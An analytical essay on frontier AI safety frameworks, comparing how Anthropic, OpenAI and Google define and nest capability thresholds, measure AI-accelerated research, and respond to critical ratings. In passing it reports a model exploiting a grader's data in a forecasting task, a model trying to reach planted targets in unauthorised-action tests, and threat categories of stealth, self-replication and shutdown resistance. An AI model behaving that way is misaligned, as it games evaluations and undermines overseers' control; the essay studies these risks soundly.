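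Anthropic joins the two alternatives with "or", so its threshold covers both. Google keeps them as separate critical levels and recommends stronger security for automation than for acceleration, so their order matters. Read literally, though, Google's descriptors allow a model to reach the higher level without the lower one. A model reaches the acceleration level only if it "has been used" to speed up AI development, but it reaches the automation level if it *can* do a team's work. A newly trained model that could replace any team, but that nobody had yet used, would reach only the automation level. Google could fix this by writing "could be used to accelerate" in the lower descriptor, though it would then have to predict the acceleration instead of measuring it.

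Google also expects acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods rather than from one model. This makes the speed of research progress a poor way to sort models, because the same model might double it at a company with plenty of computing power and skilled researchers but make little difference at another.

### Saturated tasks and staff surveys

Until the middle of 2026, Anthropic mostly needed to show that its models fell short. It once relied on automated research tasks for this, since a model that failed them probably could not speed up research much. By April 2026, the tasks could no longer show this. On every task, Mythos Preview passed the marks that Anthropic equates with four and eight hours of human work. It also passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. It made a piece of low-level chip code run 399 times as fast, above the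 40-hour mark of 300, but passed 77.2% of the tests for a new compiler, below the mark of 90%.

Some runs also exposed a weakness in the tests. In a forecasting task, the model found the data the grader used and trained its forecasts on them. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores and checked the best results by hand.

Staff opinion then became more important. METR thought the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR noted that the report also relied substantially on other non-public evidence, including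 Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the staff, one in 18 would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of employees thinking the model could already do this. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the respondents this time. It suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model.

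The questions also fit the old lower level better than the current threshold. A model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the entire staff, so a clear "no" is useful evidence that the model fails the substitution test. It is much weaker evidence that the model fails the speed test, because a researcher might be certain that no model could take over a junior colleague's job and still get several times as much done with a model's help.

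Anthropic kept Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed how they worked. The company acknowledged that this basis was hard to make clear to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting software to a different chip and caught four factual errors, despite twice asking the model to check its facts. Such examples show why the model could not replace a researcher even though it succeeded at well-defined tasks, but they do not measure how much time it saved the researchers who used it.

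For the speed test, Anthropic tracked its models' scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It also reasoned that if the index showed no overall acceleration, AI could not be causing one. The July revision of its policy describes an exception, in which AI speeds up research while other factors slow progress. Such a case would not cross the threshold, but it would matter for early warning, because the acceleration could become visible once those factors stopped offsetting it.

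### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

By November, an outside group, METR, had measured the rate directly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

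Passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* report that scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI had helped mainly by assisting researchers and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. In April, Anthropic had thought it unlikely that progress would speed up this way, before models could replace staff.

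The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On the common scale, a 12-fold increase in labour gives an overall speed of 2.2, close to METR's estimate. This agreement is weak evidence because the employees' figure comes partly from informal polls, the scale is rough, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would fit any labour increase between 4-fold and 21-fold.

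The estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the threshold of 2 was crossed, because the interval leaves nearly even odds that the true figure is above or below 2. The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest progress the company sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, but METR's main comparison was with March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping noticeably in that period, progress without it would have been slower and the true ratio higher, but the ratio would be lower if the fastest three generations beat the period's average.

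Another index might show no doubling at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined an earlier speed-up, around the arrival of reasoning models, on four measures, and one showed no sign of it. That measure used a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. As thezvi points out, including unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders also see less of the trend than the company does.

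The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so the exact figure matters less. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. In its share filing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but in its filing of 10 November it said it had met it. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

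An earlier threshold would have been useful here, and Anthropic had already published a figure that could have served as one. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A threshold at 1.5 would have used the same unit as the one at 2, and any company that reached 2 would also have passed 1.5, so the two levels would be nested by definition. They might still be hard to tell apart, because METR's interval covers both numbers, and a company might move from one to the other within months. If labour uplift kept doubling every four months, a developer would cross even the much wider band from OpenAI's High level to its fivefold speed in less than two years.

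### What falling pretraining loss implies

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of *pretraining loss*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. An unreleased model has an even lower loss.

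METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Ordinary scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

A sevenfold increase, if treated as a measure of progress, would exceed the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical descriptor, but this does not mean that OpenAI should have rated a model Critical. The descriptor concerns the time between generations of models, and its example, the step from o1 to o3, comes from a period when most of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining loss omits those gains. It hardly changed for years while the models became much more capable, so the baseline rate of improvement is close to zero and even moderate progress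 looks like an enormous acceleration.

The measure also makes companies hard to compare, because scores change with how a developer divides text into units and which data it uses. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of unseen text is small, and thezvi reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The loss figures also do not measure how much of the improvement is due to AI doing the research, which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's speed thresholds require.

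The loss data are still good evidence that progress has accelerated at a second company, by a measure unlike Anthropic's index. But they also show how easily the choice of measure can determine whether a company crosses a speed threshold. A "doubling" or a "fivefold" increase has no fixed meaning until the developer specifies the measure and the baseline period. A developer that chooses these after seeing the data can pick ones that give the result it wants.

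### Whether stealth is a step towards research

A model's ability to act without supervision, or *autonomy*, raises dangers of its own. OpenAI used to track it together with AI research in one category, called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, it split the category into three. AI self-improvement kept the High and Critical levels, because OpenAI considered it a distinct danger that needed different tests. The other two became research categories, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and ways to measure the capability:

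- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that is enough to realise a High threat such as a cyberattack.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere.

These three capabilities are not steps on one scale. A system could improve AI models inside a company's data centre, on the company's budget, without being able to keep running anywhere else. A much weaker model might copy itself onto rented computers and pay for them with stolen money, yet contribute nothing to research. OpenAI separated the capabilities, which avoided the need to rank them. It also set no thresholds for the two research categories, so a model can become much more autonomous without reaching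 a new level.

Google instead places two kinds of capability in one domain and assigns them to different levels. A model reaches the tracked level if it has enough *situational awareness* and *stealth* that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of its own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The two critical levels, acceleration and automation, concern research ability.

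A model that could do the work of any research team would probably also meet the tracked description. Such teams know how AI systems are trained and monitored, so Google would struggle to rule out that a model with the same knowledge could evade its basic checks. Because the descriptor includes "cannot rule out", doubt among the evaluators is enough to place a model at the tracked level, which makes nesting more likely. It is less certain that a model at the acceleration level would meet the tracked description. A set of narrow tools for designing chips and tuning training runs could speed up AI progress substantially with no awareness of its situation, and Google might confidently rule out any threat to human control.

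Even if every model at a critical level also met the tracked one, the levels would not form a single progression. They resemble the translation app that has to play chess at its higher level. Stealth and research ability are different capabilities, so a developer that watched a model become stealthier would learn little about how soon it could automate a laboratory. Google explains the levels in terms of risk, describing the tracked level as the point where dangers from misalignment may begin and the critical levels as points where several dangers may become severe. That is a sensible way to order precautions, but it does not show that the capabilities themselves form a progression.

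One observation fits Google's order. In assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its threat model for misaligned systems applied but its threat model for automated research did not. However, Anthropic treats these as separate thresholds and does not present one as a step towards the other. Its misalignment threshold also depends on how much people rely on a model and what they give it access to, so the same model could meet it at one company but not at another.

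Google could keep its present levels and add a tracked level for research below the acceleration level, such as a measured speed-up of 1.5 times. It could also add an upper level for stealth, covering models that can evade strong oversight as well as basic checks. Each pair of levels would then describe one kind of ability, so a model that was good at research but poor at concealment, or the reverse, would have a clear place in both.

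## What each level triggers, and how developers have redrawn the levels

A defender of Google's levels could reply that stealth and research ability do not have to form a progression, because each threshold is a separate alarm. A house may have a smoke alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm, and neither ranks above the other. Each detects one danger and calls for its own response, and both work as long as someone maintains them.

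Anthropic described its original policy in similar terms. The policy rested on *if-then commitments*, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. On this view, a commitment is sound if the capability creates the danger and the safeguards reduce it, regardless of how other thresholds are worded. A model that met a Critical descriptor but not the matching High one would trigger only the Critical commitment, and the developer would act on that.

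The objection holds for a developer that runs every test on every model and chooses safeguards for each threat separately. It also holds between domains, since nobody needs to rank dangerous chemistry capabilities against dangerous hacking capabilities. Within a domain, though, developers rely on the order of the levels. They rank the levels by name or number, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at High and "also" during development at Critical, which implies that every Critical model is also High. Its Safety Advisory Group decides when to order deeper tests of models that may be "nearing" a Critical threshold, which assumes that models move along a scale.

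For AI self-improvement, OpenAI makes the dependence explicit. It calls High an "earlier milestone", by which it needs to have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical will require. High can serve this purpose only if models reach it before Critical.

OpenAI's framework also contains an exemption that is safe only if the levels are nested. When the company fine-tunes (trains further) or compresses a model it has already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Suppose OpenAI trained such a model further on protein design, and it became useful to experts developing novel threats but no better at teaching novices. If the levels were nested, confirming that the new version was still below High would also rule out Critical. Because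 the biological levels are not nested, that finding would not rule out Critical, and the exemption gives staff little reason to check for Critical capabilities separately.

### Safeguards at each level

The table shows what each level triggers. A *safety case* is a detailed, evidence-based argument that a developer has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level.

| Level | What it triggers |
|---|---|
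| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | Security controls |
| OpenAI Critical, all three domains | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
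| Anthropic CB-1 | Filters against misuse, access controls and security controls |
| Anthropic CB-2 | The same kinds of measures, to a higher standard |
| Google tracked | A review in proportion to the risk |
| Google critical | A safety case before outside release and, for research capabilities, before large-scale internal use |

A High rating triggers different measures in each of OpenAI's domains because the threats differ. In biology, OpenAI mainly has to stop customers from misusing the model. In cybersecurity, the model could also attack the company's own systems, so OpenAI needs safeguards before its staff use the model widely. These differences support the separate-alarms view between domains, and two models rated High may therefore operate under quite different precautions.

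OpenAI needs safeguards earlier for a Critical model than for a High one. If the company wrongly rates a model below High, it can still correct the mistake before release, but if it rates a Critical model as High, the danger may already exist inside the company while it is still designing safeguards for customers.

Anthropic distinguishes its biological levels mostly by the strength of their safeguards, but the higher standard at CB-2 is a recommendation to the whole industry. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of the policy committed Anthropic itself to at least its existing AI Safety Level 3 protections at both of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the guaranteed minimum was the same at both levels.

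Google added its safety case requirement for internal use in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that models able to accelerate AI research could also cause harm without anyone directing them to, and that developers will probably build such models into their own work. A review held just before public release would come too late to address that risk.

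### A model that reaches only the upper level

A model might help experts design new biological agents but be unable to guide a novice through a known procedure. Under OpenAI's framework, this model would be Critical and not High, so the halt clause and the safeguards during development would apply.

The rules for release are less clear. OpenAI would almost certainly say that this model needs protection against misuse, because the framework requires the company to reduce the remaining risk sufficiently, but its table of biological safeguards lists that protection only under High. The safeguards OpenAI has built for High also might not suit the model. For example, *trust-based access* limits a model to people whom OpenAI does not expect to misuse it. If the company judged trust mainly by scientific credentials, it would give access to trained biologists, who are its concern at Critical, because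 the check would be designed to exclude the novices who concern it at High.

Anthropic's minimum protections would apply to the same model, since reaching either threshold triggers them. Anthropic would also recommend the higher CB-2 standard to the industry. The missing CB-1 finding would not matter if the company tested for CB-2 directly, as it did with its Mythos models.

A better example for Google is the set of narrow tools that speeds up AI research but has no situational awareness. The tools would reach the critical level for acceleration without reaching the tracked level for stealth. Google would still prepare a safety case, and would lose only the early notice that the tracked level should have given.

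In each case, a developer that ran the upper-level test would learn that the upper-level safeguards were due. Nesting matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to run that test. It also affects safeguard design, because a developer can't simply strengthen a filter built for novices if the upper level concerns experts.

### Whether OpenAI should have halted Astra

OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models resembles clauses in other developers' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before a developer can put the right protections in place.

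OpenAI had not even set a standard for those protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's public finding | What OpenAI stopped or continued |
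|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Continued some training and tests; kept many workloads and the largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Prepared for release; still held back some smaller experimental runs |

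OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to that breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of these steps completely halted Astra's development after 7 August.

Whether OpenAI broke its own halt clause depends partly on when the clause took effect. The company did not announce that Astra was Critical until 1 September, so it could argue that the clause had not applied before then. But the framework also requires "extreme caution" and extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. This ruled out treating Astra as an ordinary High model in August, and OpenAI did not treat it as one.

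OpenAI has a stronger defence in the word "specified", because the clause required the company only to specify a Critical standard, not to meet one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after its internal finding, OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, and let activities continue only if they met them. If that list counts as a Critical standard, OpenAI specified one almost immediately.

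That is a generous reading. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described security requirements that the company had defined over the preceding weeks and had only started to implement. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back the larger training runs while it set higher bars for them. The framework's High standard is in an appendix, but OpenAI included no comparable document for Critical in its three announcements. When it announced the rating on 1 September, it did not mention the halt clause.

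OpenAI in effect replaced a halt of the whole project with a halt of every activity that failed the new controls. There are good reasons to prefer the narrower halt. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests that showed Astra was Critical and the training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also gave safety work priority when it moved workloads to the more secure systems. The new controls required more computing power, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to what the monitored work used.

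Even so, the company wrote the new rule after a model had triggered the threshold, while it was preparing a release. Anyone who relied on the 2025 text would have expected development to stop first. A developer that wants others to trust its upper level should write down its response before any model reaches that level, or admit that it hasn't decided.

The safeguards for Astra do form a progression with those for High. OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against the model acting without authorisation, the same two dangers that its cyber safeguards cover at High. To test for unauthorised action, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence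 that OpenAI had reduced a failure it already knew about, but weaker evidence about failures it had not thought to test for.

### Removing levels: OpenAI's Low and Medium

Developers have also changed the levels themselves. OpenAI's first framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, limited the development and deployment of models according to four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work.

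Removing the two levels makes sense if the purpose of a level is to trigger a response, because a level that triggers none is then unnecessary. The removal also reduced the number of adjacent pairs in each domain from three to one, so OpenAI has fewer descriptors to write and fewer boundaries to defend. Perie similarly advises school boards to use as few levels as the purpose allows.

Everything below High is now one band, so the ratings no longer show progress toward High. Suppose a company releases three models in a year. The first is weak in biology, the second can explain standard procedures, and the third almost meets the High descriptor. With a Medium level, the company could report that the second model had moved up, and start preparing. Without one, it rates all three below High, and a fourth model rated High would surprise anyone who reads only the ratings. OpenAI can still track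 its test scores internally, and it promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

Removing the lower levels did not improve the step from High to Critical. In biology, that step still changes both the user, from novice to expert, and the threat, from known to novel. Removal can repair a faulty pair only if the developer deletes one of its two thresholds or merges them, as Anthropic did for AI research.

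### Inserting a level: Google's tracked levels

Google went in the opposite direction. In September 2025, it sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. A threshold reserved for extreme dangers gives less warning of lesser ones. On 17 April 2026, Google added tracked levels in certain domains to help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner".

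An inserted level splits the band below the old threshold in two. A model that Google would earlier have recorded as below critical is now either below tracked or between tracked and critical. The old threshold doesn't move, so earlier decisions about critical models remain valid, and Google can match its review to the risk. This is like adding a Basic level below Proficient on a school test without changing the Proficient cut score.

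Of Google's two insertions, the one for biological and similar weapons worked better, because the new level is nearly a lower step on the same scale. The new level for AI research concerns stealth, so a model can approach the acceleration threshold without that progress showing up at the new level.

Inserting a level also adds a boundary to measure. If the new boundary is too close to the old one for tests to distinguish them, the new level provides no additional warning. Google therefore needs results for models on both sides of the tracked threshold before anyone can tell how much earlier the warning would come.

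### Giving up the ladder: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's original policy had a second set of levels, for safeguards. A model that reached a given capability threshold needed the matching *AI Safety Level*, or ASL. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. Like OpenAI, it had labeled a top level before deciding what that level would require.

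In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned this ladder in version 3.0 of the policy. It gave several reasons, and the one most relevant to vertical articulation is what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models did well on most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

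This failure to distinguish models on either side of a threshold would have occurred even if every pair of levels had been perfectly nested. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but a company has a weak case for asking others to slow down if it can't say whether its own model is dangerous.

Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that the higher levels might require safeguards no company could provide alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, and the report judged this standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose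 of the policy.

Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report explains how a model's capabilities, the possible threats and the existing safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. This argument now serves much of the purpose that the ladder of levels used to serve. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

A Risk Report can more easily describe a model that does not fit the levels. For the model that helps only experts, Anthropic could explain that novices gain little and specialists gain a lot, and choose its safeguards accordingly. Under a system of levels, it would first have to assign the model to one. But a written argument is harder to check than a rule. Similarly, a school that replaced grades with written reports would no longer have to defend its cut scores, but parents would find it harder to tell whether it had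 lowered its standards.

GovAI's assessment of version 3.0, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, is cautiously favourable. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. They think this makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think that disclosing high risk in a report will attract less attention than a pause would. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

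Williams and Freund also report an argument against the system of levels itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This incentive is strongest where the boundary is vague, because the company can then conclude that the model is below the threshold without contradicting its own evidence.

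Overall, they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company will not keep. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and must get outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own policies without publishing as much in return.

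Anthropic abandoned the safeguard ladder, but it still has to decide whether each new model meets the CB-1 and CB-2 capability thresholds.

### Ordering models by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a scale that does not depend on descriptors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and agree not to go below a certain value until they had reached a concrete safety milestone. On 30 November, the company adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds.

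To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns probabilities to everything that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*-th, and there are *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the pretraining loss that METR analysed, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. The middle column below converts Pachocki's figures, which come from OpenAI's own code, to probabilities in the same way, assuming they use natural logarithms.

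| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

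Thresholds on this scale are nested by definition. If developers agreed on limits at 0.75 and 0.70, every model that reached 0.70 would also have reached 0.75, and a model at 0.73 would fall between them. Nobody would have to compare novices with experts or decide what "many" means. No pair of written descriptors in the current frameworks guarantees nesting this strongly.

The guarantee holds only if different developers' scores are comparable, and Pachocki accepts that this is a difficulty. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI raised the same objection. The choice of text also affects which models look capable. Pachocki notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor measure of their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. A model built for biological design might also predict code badly and still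 be dangerous.

A model's rank on this scale is also a poor guide to what it can do. OpenAI's models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Since those two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, a perplexity threshold would have detected little of this progress. The measure also doesn't capture specialised training. GPT-5.6-Cyber is Sol with further training, so a score for their shared base model could not distinguish them, even if one became much better at exploiting software.

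Equal steps in perplexity also don't represent equal steps in ability. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. The step from 0.75 to 0.70 could therefore matter far more than the one from 0.80 to 0.75, and developers could not tell in advance where to set the next limit.

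Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The table above therefore records what OpenAI found after building the models. A descriptor, by contrast, names the ability that causes concern, but models may not acquire that ability before the one named at the next level.

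OpenAI has not set a first limit or a date, but it has suggested that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on *monitorability*, which it describes as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This suits a measure that does not predict particular abilities, because good monitoring helps against whichever ones appear. However, developers could not use monitorability criteria to decide whether a model at 0.70 needed stricter filters on virology or a smaller group of cybersecurity testers. Evaluators would still have to test the model against descriptions of specific dangers.
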